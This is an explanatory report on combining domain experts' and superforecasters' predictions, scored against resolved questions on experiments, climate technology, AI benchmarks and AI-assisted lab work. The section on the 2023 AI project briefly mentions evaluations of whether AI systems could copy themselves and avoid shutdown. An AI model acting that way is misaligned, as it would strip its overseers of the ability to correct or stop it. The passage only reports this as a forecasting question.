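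Across all 100 claims, the two groups' judgments had a correlation of only 0.48, which leaves some room for averaging to improve accuracy. If both sets of forecasts had the same mean and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the mean squared gap between them would be about 0.023. If the groups were also equally accurate, averaging their forecasts would improve the Brier score by about 0.006. Detecting that improvement would take several hundred replications, so the project's 29 would have been too few even if it had scored the combined forecasts. The beginners also had no forecasting record.

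### Societal change

Experiments may be unusually artificial forecasting targets. The Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of social scientists, instead predicted a year of monthly figures for trends such as political polarization, life satisfaction and racial bias. In its 2023 results, the social scientists were on average no more accurate than simple statistical rules or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports a similar result for experiments, using data that include the key-pressing forecasts.

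According to the UCLA Anderson Review, teams that had published on a topic forecast it more accurately, but people's confidence in their own expertise didn't predict accuracy. In the key-pressing study, by contrast, publications made no difference. The results may differ because someone who studies polarization knows how the measure has moved in the past, while nobody had past key-pressing scores to draw on.

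Teams with members from several disciplines also did better. That is encouraging for mixed groups, but the teams chose their own members, and the ones that recruited widely may have been more capable or diligent to begin with. They also worked out their forecasts together, so we can't tell from their success how an average of separate forecasts would have done.

### Free rides to the pharmacy

In November 2022, researchers sent text messages encouraging COVID-19 boosters to more than three million customers of CVS, a US pharmacy chain. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of reminder and an eighth message that added a free return trip by Lyft, a ride-hailing service. A megastudy is a single experiment that tests many interventions at once.

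They asked 199 laypeople and 163 behavioral scientists with doctorates to predict the vaccination rate for each message, after telling them the rate among customers who received none (about 5%). The last column below gives an estimated prediction for the two groups combined, with their medians weighted equally. All figures are increases in percentage points.

| Message | Actual increase | Scientists' forecast | Laypeople's forecast | Estimated equal mix |
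|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free ride | 1.0 | 6.6 | 20.1 | 13.3 |
| Reminders only (average of seven) | 1.1 | 3.4 | 12.2 | 7.8 |

Both groups overestimated the effects of all eight messages, so combining their forecasts could not cancel their errors. The combined forecast would have had more than twice the scientists' error on both rows. Neither group ranked the messages well either. The correlation with the actual effects was 0.24 for the scientists' forecasts and −0.01 for the laypeople's, although the actual effects differed so little that there was not much to rank.

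Milkman and colleagues suggest that forecasters failed to allow for the low starting rate. Earlier reminder campaigns had raised vaccination by up to 4 percentage points, but from starting rates in double digits. If a reminder raises a 20% rate by 4 points, the same proportional effect on a 5% rate is 1 point, which is about what happened.

Trained forecasters might well have made that adjustment, and their predictions combined with the scientists' could then have been more accurate than the scientists' alone. That would depend on whom the forecasters trusted. Forecasters who just repeated the published effects would have been as wrong as the scientists, for the same reason.

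### A hundred projects, and who to add

Researchers can be much more accurate than the public. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Lergetporer, Potrafke and colleagues (2026) asked 127 professional economists and 6,200 German households to forecast the results of an experiment on education policy. The households were far less accurate, both about average outcomes and about the effects of the treatments. Showing them a well-chosen number to start from, or paying them for accuracy, improved their forecasts by about as much as a university education did, but they remained well behind the economists. An equal mix of the two groups' forecasts would probably have been less accurate than the economists' forecasts alone.

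Combining different kinds of expert can work better than combining experts with non-experts. Chu, Voelkel and colleagues (2024), in *Academics Are More Specific, and Practitioners More Sensitive, in Forecasting Interventions*, studied forecasts of attempts to strengthen Americans' democratic attitudes. The academics were better at identifying interventions that would fail, and the practitioners, who work on the problem directly, were better at identifying those that would succeed. A plain average needs this pattern, in which each group does better where the other does worse. But the same pattern would appear if the practitioners were just more optimistic about everything, since a person who expects every intervention to work will never miss a success. Averaging would then help only if the truth lay between the two groups' forecasts.

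The broadest evidence comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect forecasts of their own studies before the results are known. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzes all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024, with 53,298 forecasts and results for 66 of the projects. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in the study's field did not help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. Forecasters who did well on one study tended to do well on others, so the selected forecasters' advantage in the key-pressing experiment was probably not unique to it.

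Forecasters on the platform also overestimated effects on average, as they did in the vaccination study. DellaVigna and Vivalt therefore recommend shrinking the combined forecast toward zero and giving more weight to accurate people. With a shared bias this large, shrinking can matter more than who is in the pool. In the vaccination study, halving the scientists' forecast for reminders would have cut its error from 2.3 percentage points to 0.6, while averaging it with the laypeople's would have raised the error to 6.7. (Nobody knew in advance that half was a good choice, but a record of past overestimates would have pointed the same way.)

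Some work in this field is now shifting from human forecasters to computational models. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament* is a contest for models that forecast the results of randomized trials. Its first round opens in December 2026 with $500,000 in prizes. The organizers cite recent work in which language models predicted the effects of survey experiments no worse than people did.

The most promising group on the Social Science Prediction Platform for testing combined human forecasts is a panel of motivated people who forecast repeatedly. They were more accurate than other forecasters, though repeat forecasters in general were not. Of all the groups in these studies, this panel most resembles trained forecasters. Specialists have also forecast on the platform, so researchers could run the fair test described earlier on any questions that both the panel and specialists answered.

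## What happens when experts and forecasters see each other's forecasts

An organizer can collect predictions from domain experts and trained forecasters separately and average them. The organizer can also show each group the other's numbers or reasons, let everyone revise, and pool the revised predictions, which are called cross-informed forecasts. Individuals usually become more accurate after this exchange, but their pooled forecast may not, because averaging the original predictions would have achieved part of the same gain.

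### Better individual forecasts, more similar errors

Suppose the experts forecast 90 cases, the trained forecasters forecast 130, and the true number is 100. The average forecast is 110. If each group sees the other's forecast and moves halfway to the average, the new forecasts are 100 and 120. The groups' mean error has halved, from 20 to 10, but the average forecast is still 110. A study that scored only individual forecasts would report a large benefit from the exchange, even though the combined forecast was no more accurate.

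To improve the pool, an exchange has to spread knowledge or correct mistakes by enough to make up for the loss of independence. If two groups are equally accurate, with mean squared error σ² and error correlation ρ, their average has a mean squared error of σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Suppose that talking to each other raises the correlation from 0.4 to 0.8:

| | Each group's typical miss | Error correlation | The average's typical miss |
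|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 20 | 0.4 | 16.7 |
| Exchange corrects serious mistakes | 17 | 0.8 | 16.1 |
| Exchange mostly produces agreement | 19 | 0.8 | 18.0 |

In the last row, both groups' forecasts improve slightly, but the average of the two gets worse. This could happen if people who were right about a question defer to confident people who were wrong. With these correlations, sharing forecasts improves the average only if each group's squared error falls by more than 22%.

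Discussion can lead forecasters to correct simple mistakes. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked people to forecast how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count per two-minute tow in one part of the Great Barrier Reef. One participant answered 60, then admitted the error during the discussion and changed the answer to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. If the other seven members of a group of eight averaged 1, that correction would move the group's average from 8.4 to 0.95.

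Exchanging numbers without reasons has a worse record. Giberson's *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* summarizes a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues in which seeing other people's estimates made participants' estimates less diverse without making their average more accurate. In a model by Granovskiy (2015), social influence improves a group's performance only if its initial guesses are biased, because the influence then removes wrong outlying opinions.

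The type of question also matters. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports that, in laboratory tests of an anonymous exchange, the group's final accuracy depended strongly on how likely people were to answer the question confidently but wrongly. Participants who admitted to being undecided did most of the learning. Experts and forecasters who are sure of the same wrong answer would probably learn little from each other.

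### Counting shared evidence too often

Two groups can rely on the same evidence without talking to each other. Suppose 20 people see the same ten tosses of a fair coin, seven of which land heads. Each person also sees ten private tosses, and half of the group's 200 private tosses land heads. Everyone gives equal weight to the shared and private tosses, so their average estimate of the chance of heads is 60%. Someone who saw all 210 tosses would estimate 51%. The average gives half its weight to the ten shared tosses, and adding more people would not fix this.

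Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, propose also asking people to guess the average of everyone else's estimates. In the coin example, each person expects the others to have seen the same seven heads and, on average, private tosses in line with that person's own estimate, so the guesses average 65%. The guesses are further from the truth than the estimates because they depend more on the shared tosses. Palley and Soll's "minimal pivot" therefore moves the average estimate away from the average guess by the size of the gap between them, from 60% to 55%.

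Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, suggests moving twice as far, which gives 50% here. He proves that, in large crowds that fit his model, this is the largest correction of its kind that never has a higher expected squared error than the plain average. He also tested both corrections on data from earlier experiments, including Palley and Soll's:

| Task | Cut in error, minimal pivot | Cut in error, double pivot |
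|---|---|---|
| Coins, everyone has a private sample | 29% | 30% |
| Coins, only some people have a private sample | 16% | 27% |
| Coins, "experts" all see the same extra sample | 8% | 8% |
| Grocery prices | 7% | 13% |
| First-round college basketball games | 1% | 1% |

The coin experiment in which the "experts" all see the same extra sample most resembles a panel of specialists and generalists, because specialists in a field have often read the same papers. Pivoting helped less in this experiment than in the other coin experiments, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant. The participants weren't real experts or trained forecasters, so the result is only weak evidence of how well pivoting would work on a mixed pool.

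Discussion can make this problem better or worse. If the 20 people told each other about all their private tosses, each could work out the 51% alone. But if one person circulates a news article and everyone adjusts for it, the article becomes more shared evidence that the average overweights. Tausczik and Boons, in *Distributed Knowledge in Crowds*, describe a large body of research finding that small groups tend to concentrate on information their members already share. For example, an epidemiologist who knows about a reporting delay may never mention it in a discussion about the published case counts.

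### Random assignment to teams

The best controlled evidence on exchange comes from the Good Judgment Project's first-year experiment, which randomly assigned volunteers to work alone, to work alone but see the crowd's forecasts, or to join teams. These are the scores that Mellers and colleagues report for people who had also received probability training, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better:

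| | Forecasts in a question's first week | Forecasts in its last week |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone, with the crowd's forecasts | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| In a team | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Seeing the crowd's forecasts improved accuracy, and working in teams improved it more, especially late in the period a question was open, when members had had time to share news. Within teams, people who commented more were more accurate, though the correlation was only about 0.2 and may partly reflect diligence. The teams had also received extra training in explaining forecasts and giving constructive criticism, so their advantage didn't come purely from exchanging information.

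Teamwork occasionally made an inaccurate forecast worse. One question asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 and untrained people working alone scored 1.31 (higher is worse), roughly equivalent to constant forecasts of 15% and 19%. The teams' lower forecast may still have been reasonable, since the killing surprised everyone.

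Those are averages of individual scores, which could improve without the combined forecast improving. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* is more relevant because it compares combined forecasts. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the project randomly assigned participants to a prediction market, independent polls or team polls, and left out the superforecasters. Over two ten-month seasons, the team polls gave the most accurate forecasts once an algorithm had weighted people by their records, favored recent forecasts and recalibrated the result. The simple mean of poll forecasts was less accurate than the market.

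So exchange among generalists improved the pooled forecast as well as individual forecasts, at least when a good algorithm combined them. The pooled forecast may have improved less. Kokotajlo quotes figures from the project in which teams did 23% better than individuals on average, but ordinary teams did only about 10% better than the wisdom of the crowd. This would make sense if teamwork and averaging provide some of the same benefit, although the two figures may not come from the same questions.

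Drawing on the same trials, Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* to a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The company argues that discussion and updating are essential to how superforecasters normally work. It has a commercial interest in this argument, but the objection also applies to tests of mixed pools. If a test lets the mixed group discuss its forecasts but not the single groups, it would mostly measure the value of discussion.

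### Estimate, discuss, estimate again

Organizers who want the benefits of discussion without pressure to conform often use the Delphi method. Experts answer anonymously over several rounds, and a facilitator shows them the group's answers between rounds. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues review the method's mixed record in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. Experts' answers tend to converge over the rounds but don't always become more accurate. Improvement seems to depend on whether the feedback includes the experts' reasons.

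Hanea and colleagues use a variant called IDEA, for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. Participants research a question and privately give a best estimate with upper and lower bounds. They then see the group's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who encourages them to clear up ambiguous wording and look for contrary evidence. They don't have to reach a consensus. Each person privately gives a second estimate, and the organizers combine these mathematically.

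Researchers tested the IDEA protocol in the same IARPA tournament as the Good Judgment Project, with 150 participants and 155 questions. Most participants' average Brier scores improved after discussion. The correlations between people's answers, which discussion might have raised, were effectively the same before and after. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement*, which also analyzes geopolitical forecasts, describes the loss of independence as relatively modest and says that better group accuracy made up for it. In *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, Hanea, Wintle and colleagues (2016) also found that the method did well compared with an equally weighted linear pool and a prediction market.

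The Great Barrier Reef study makes it possible to compare the value of discussion with the value of averaging. Hemming and colleagues randomly divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups. Fifty-eight stayed for both rounds, and 13 of the 14 questions had usable answers. These are median errors on a logarithmic scale:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.042 | 0.035 |
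| Group averages | 0.031 | 0.027 |

Averaging the original estimates helped more than discussion alone, and doing both worked best. Discussion improved individuals' estimates more reliably than it improved group averages. When individuals changed a best estimate, a median of 67% of their changes were improvements, compared with 52% for the group averages.

Neither this study nor the geopolitical one had a control group that revised its estimates without discussion, so some of the improvement could have come from a second look at the question or from newer information. For example, media reports of coral bleaching were spreading while participants in the reef study were revising their forecasts.

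### Exchanges between experts and trained forecasters

In the 2020 vaccine panel, experts and forecasters could influence each other mostly through the pooled forecast, which participants saw partway through each survey. McAndrew and colleagues say in one place that participants saw it on the 20th of the month and in another that they saw it on the 25th. They don't compare accuracy before and after that date, so we can't tell from the panel's scores whether seeing the pooled forecast helped. Metaculus stored the individual forecasts, so someone with access to them could make the comparison.

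The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, was a much more ambitious attempt to bring the groups together. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then joined mixed teams. In the fourth and last stage, they saw another team's reasoning and could update again.

This design saved forecasts at each stage, so it could separate the effect of talking to one's own group from the effect of talking to the other. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite payments for persuading others. At the end, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

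When hardly anyone changes their forecast after an exchange, little knowledge spreads and the forecasts stay about as independent as they were, so the final pool should perform much like one based on the initial forecasts. The announcement doesn't compare accuracy across the four stages, and the institute left it to future work to assess the value of the interactions. Forecasts for 2050 and 2100 can't be scored yet, but resolved short-term questions could show whether the small revisions were improvements. Any such analysis should follow the same people throughout, because a change in the experts' median could simply reflect who left. A commenter on the announcement notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

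The format may also have discouraged people from changing their minds. One participant often waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten the details. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complex topics and wanted live calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

The Forecasting Research Institute's next project, published as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, fixed some of these problems. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical of the danger for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. All of the worried participants were domain experts, while the skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

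| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Participants could summarize the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed. The exchange may not have caused even the small changes in their forecasts. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because politicians and the public began paying more attention to the dangers of AI after GPT-4 came out.

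The exchange also changed the forecast of a mixed pool much less than the choice of formula for combining the two groups would. Averaging the two groups' medians gives 12.6% before the project and 10.1% after it, while averaging the log-odds of those medians gives 1.8% before and 1.7% after.

The institute selected these participants because they disagreed, so the results are weak evidence of how far typical experts and superforecasters would move. There are also no accuracy results yet, because the main question concerns 2100 and most of the shorter-term questions won't resolve until 2030. Until then, we can't tell whether the participants were right to resist the arguments they heard.

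### Putting both skills in one person

An organizer could also train experts in forecasting or brief forecasters on the subject, instead of having the two groups exchange forecasts. The Good Judgment Project's short course on probability made volunteers chosen at random to take it more accurate, but they were mostly well-educated generalists, not specialists answering questions in their own field. In the Hypermind contest, people with backgrounds in both the subject and forecasting succeeded more often, but there were only 11 of them, and nobody had assigned them to acquire the second skill.

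There is little evidence that briefing forecasters helps. In Stastny and Lehner's study, reading specialists' intelligence reports did not significantly improve other analysts' own forecasts. Background material can also make forecasters' errors more alike. Hemming and colleagues suspect that their participants anchored on the past data they received, and recommend withholding such data until after the first estimate. If the experts write the briefing, the forecasters' first estimates will not be independent of the experts' views.

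A person with both skills also has to be considerably more accurate than either an expert or a forecaster to replace a pair of them. If the expert and the forecaster are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the average of their forecasts has 30% less squared error than either forecast alone, and a single person would have to match that. Several people with both skills could form their own pool, but their errors may be highly correlated if they have all learned the same subject and the same forecasting methods.

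### Experts write the scenarios, forecasters estimate the odds

*A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article by J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, proposed giving experts and forecasters different jobs. Experts would imagine several ways the future could unfold and identify early signs of each. Forecasters would then estimate the probability of those signs and update their estimates as news arrived. Kokotajlo describes a similar idea of Tetlock's, in which "hedgehogs" with one big theory supply detailed causal models and interesting questions for superforecasters to evaluate.

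Suppose experts think a scenario has a 40% chance if a certain sign appears within two years and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If they also think the sign is 60% likely, the scenario's overall probability is

0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%.

If trained forecasters give the sign only a 20% chance, the overall probability falls to 16%. This method uses the forecasters for the short-term question, where the evidence for their skill is strongest and their forecasts will soon be scored. But the result still depends on the experts' estimates of 40% and 10%, which may remain untested for decades.

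The available evidence for the proposal is indirect. In the Good Judgment Project's first year, volunteers with scenario training were more accurate than those with no training but less accurate than those with probability training. This gives some support to thinking in scenarios, but the volunteers created their own scenarios, so it doesn't test whether scenarios from specialists would help trained forecasters.

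The 2023 AI project tried the proposal's idea of finding early signs. Participants looked for questions, most resolving by 2030, whose answers would most change their views about catastrophe by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, on average, so even perfect forecasts of such signs would leave most of the gap.

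## How each group and their average did on resolved AI questions

Enough shorter-term questions have resolved to show how experts and superforecasters did on them, though nobody can yet score forecasts about AI in 2100. The largest set comes from the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 89 experts and 80 superforecasters who took part stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published its scoring of the 38 questions that had resolved.

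Across those questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and wasn't statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But the groups differed in accuracy on the AI results that the institute highlights.

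### Four surprises about AI

The institute reports how much probability each group gave to the results that AI went on to achieve on three benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% | 16.1% |
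| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 31.8% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| Mean Brier score, if each is a yes/no event | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

The experts were closer to the outcome on every question, so giving the superforecasters any weight would have made the forecast worse. An equal average would have beaten the experts only if the mean squared gap between the two groups' forecasts had exceeded 0.47, and the actual gap was 0.026. Extremizing the combined forecast, by averaging the groups' log-odds and doubling the result, would have given a Brier score of 0.90, worse than the superforecasters alone.

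Four results are weak evidence, though, especially because the institute singled them out as surprises. All four also depended on how fast AI models improved. If the results were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply a 1 in 500 chance that all four would happen and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000, which favors the experts by 65 to 1. If the results were so closely linked that an olympiad gold guaranteed the other three, the chances would be 8.6% and 2.3%, which favors the experts by less than 4 to 1.

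The timing of AI's olympiad gold was partly luck. Google's and OpenAI's models solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If the exam had included one more hard problem, AI would probably have missed gold that year, and the superforecasters' 2.3% would have scored slightly better than the experts' 8.6%.

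An equal average of the two groups' forecasts could still beat both groups over a longer run of similar questions. If both groups kept giving the same spread of probabilities, and the events happened equally often whatever the forecast, the average would do best when between 17% and 25% of the events happened. The superforecasters alone would do best if fewer happened, and the experts alone if more did. So the average wins only if the experts' forecasts are somewhat too high and the superforecasters' are too low, but on these four questions both groups' forecasts were much too low.

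One participant later recalled that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Reasoning from past cases is sensible and has worked well for superforecasters on other subjects, but it did not predict AI progress well.

### The same optimism about climate technology

The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters on two questions about climate technology, but this time it made them less accurate. Both questions asked about 2024:

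| | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Equal average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $4.00 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.01 |

Both groups were too optimistic about both technologies, so averaging their forecasts couldn't cancel out their errors. The average would have missed the cost of hydrogen by $3.50, compared with $3.00 for the superforecasters and $4.00 for the experts.

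The experts in both fields expected more technical progress than the superforecasters did, which helped them where progress was fast and hurt them where it was slow. The six results suggest that this difference could explain the experts' lead on AI more simply than their knowledge of it, but six are too few to settle whether the AI experts knew something specific or were just more hopeful. They should get extra weight on the next AI question if they had special knowledge, but if they were just more hopeful, extra weight would help only while AI progress keeps exceeding expectations.

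A rule fitted to the AI results alone would have failed on climate. Giving the experts a weight of 2 and the superforecasters a weight of −1, which moves the forecast past the experts' own and away from the superforecasters', would have cut the Brier score on the four AI results to 0.40. The same weights would have given forecasts of $2.50 for the cost of hydrogen and 0.88 million tonnes for captured CO₂, both worse than either group's forecast.

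An equal mix protects against choosing the wrong group for a subject. It might also have beaten both groups over all 38 questions, because they were about equally accurate overall and each was closer on some questions. But the institute found this equal accuracy by comparing participants' individual scores, and the key-pressing experiment showed that groups can rank differently once their members' forecasts are averaged.

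### What the median gained, and what a ruler could do

The median was more accurate than individual forecasts by about 1 standard deviation, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Testing whether mixing the groups helps requires separate accuracy scores for the experts' median and the superforecasters' median, which the institute's summary doesn't give.

Each group alone was large enough to provide nearly all the benefit of averaging. If everyone were equally accurate and any two people's errors had a correlation of 0.5, regardless of group, averaging the 80 superforecasters would provide 99% of the reduction in squared error from averaging all 169 participants. Any further benefit from mixing the groups depends on how correlated errors are within and between them, which comparing the overall median with individuals doesn't show.

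The institute also compared the forecasts with two rules that require no judgment, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. There was weak evidence that the crowd's median forecast beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule is very unlikely to have done well on AI benchmarks, where scores were rising quickly. Still, someone who simply extended past trends could have matched the combined judgment of 169 people on this set of questions. An organizer choosing a second source to combine with a panel of experts therefore has reason to consider an extended trend line as well as a panel of superforecasters, and a fair test would compare the two.

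The scores were also of little use in deciding whose long-run forecasts to believe. The institute divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100. Accuracy had close to zero correlation with the forecasts for each of the long-term risks, so giving more weight to the most accurate participants would not consistently have raised or lowered the forecasts.

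### Earlier contests on AI benchmarks

Experts don't always expect faster progress than trained forecasters. In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, whose group produced the MATH benchmark, commissioned a contest on Hypermind to forecast AI progress. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH to reach 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt wrote in *AI forecasting one year in* that these forecasts seemed aggressive at the time but turned out to be too low. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, nearly the level forecast for 2025.

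Steinhardt, a leading specialist on the benchmark, found the forecasters' numbers surprisingly high, but they turned out to be too low. Averaging in a lower forecast from Steinhardt would have increased the crowd's error. Steinhardt never registered a number, and one person can't represent a field, but the episode is a reason not to treat the experts' lead in the 2022 tournament as a general rule.

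Metaculus forecasters in a tournament on AI progress also underestimated progress on benchmarks, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. But they overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They slightly overestimated economic indicators too, though this could have been chance. Raising all their forecasts to correct for pessimism about AI would therefore have improved some and made others worse.

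These AI forecasts were also less informative than usual for the site. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, they averaged a log score of 0.70 when the questions closed, compared with 2.17 for all of the site's resolved questions about quantities. About 70% had a positive score, meaning they beat a maximally uncertain forecast. The tournament didn't score a separate group of experts, so we can't tell whether experts would have corrected the crowd or agreed with it.

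The experts in the 2022 tournament may have started closer to the truth on the cost of training AI models and then moved away from it. Their initial forecasts were much higher than the superforecasters', but the experts lowered theirs after discussion. One reader of the tournament's report thought even the experts' initial forecasts looked too low.

### AI and biology: one shared miss and one measured mix

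Two studies asked experts and superforecasters about AI's ability to help with dangerous biological work. The first, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

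Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly and outscored 94% of the expert virologists, who averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties with internet access.

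Both groups' dates were after 2030, so their average was too, and pooling the groups could not have corrected this error. The error also affects the study's risk forecasts. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the test, and superforecasters gave similar answers. Anyone using the 0.3% as a forecast would have relied on a view of AI that was out of date by the time the study appeared.

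The other study compared how a mixed pool and both groups did on the same AI questions, which is very rare in this field. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked for forecasts of a randomized trial that began in mid-2025. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks, such as assembling pieces of DNA. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use AI models. Thirty superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices in each arm of the trial would complete all three tasks.

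| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8.2% | 16.2% |
| Experts of both kinds (47) | 20% | 40% |
| Everyone (77) | 12% | 27% |
| Outcome | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The mixed pool did worse than the superforecasters alone on both questions, missing by about 5 and 22 percentage points compared with 2 and 11. Averaging the two groups' medians, which weights them equally, would have done slightly worse than taking the median of everyone. Both groups were too high on both questions, so giving the experts any weight could not have helped.

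The virologists did worst, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. They greatly overestimated how well novices would do with just the internet, so part of their error had nothing to do with AI. People who have done a procedure for years may forget how hard it was to learn. A trained forecaster who knew only that beginners had to finish three difficult tasks in eight weeks might be less likely to make that mistake.

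The differences between superforecasters and experts weren't statistically significant, and both questions came from one trial. However, the ranking of the three groups stayed the same in more than 75% of the random samples that Parry and colleagues drew from their data. On a wider set of 12 questions, the 15 most accurate people included 10 of the 30 superforecasters, five of the 30 biosecurity experts and none of the 17 virologists. This makes it less likely that the superforecasters' lead came from two lucky guesses.

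The superforecasters' caution about AI made their forecasts less accurate on the benchmarks but more accurate here. They expected AI to raise the novices' success rate by 8 percentage points and the experts expected 20, but it made no significant difference. Forecasters can underestimate an AI model's score on a written test and still overestimate how much the model helps a beginner in the lab. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for newer ones.

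### Early results from the expert panel

The AI panel that Murphy and colleagues set up will eventually provide a much larger test, but the evidence so far comes from a few questions whose answers are clear or nearly clear.

In late 2025, panelists forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and each was worth almost 7 points. The apparent five years of expected progress therefore came from just a few problems.

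The institute doesn't report the superforecasters' median for that question, but it says the two groups usually give similar forecasts, and experts tend to expect more progress when they differ. If experts also expected more progress here, the average of the two groups would have been further off than the experts' forecast.

On another question, the groups agreed so closely that mixing them could hardly matter. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how many hours they take skilled humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the spring of 2026, experts expected this length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters expected 3.5. An equal average would be 3.45 hours, three minutes from each group's forecast. The best model had already reached 3 hours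 and 6 minutes by the time the survey closed.

Benjamin Todd, a panelist who writes about AI, reviewed these and other forecasts in October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

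Todd selected these questions rather than scoring the whole panel. Todd also argued in an early 2025 article that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, and so might be more likely to notice cases where AI beat expectations. But the numbers are easy to check, and each group erred in the same direction as in the 2022 tournament.

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026, so the median forecast of these domain experts was nearly three decades too late.

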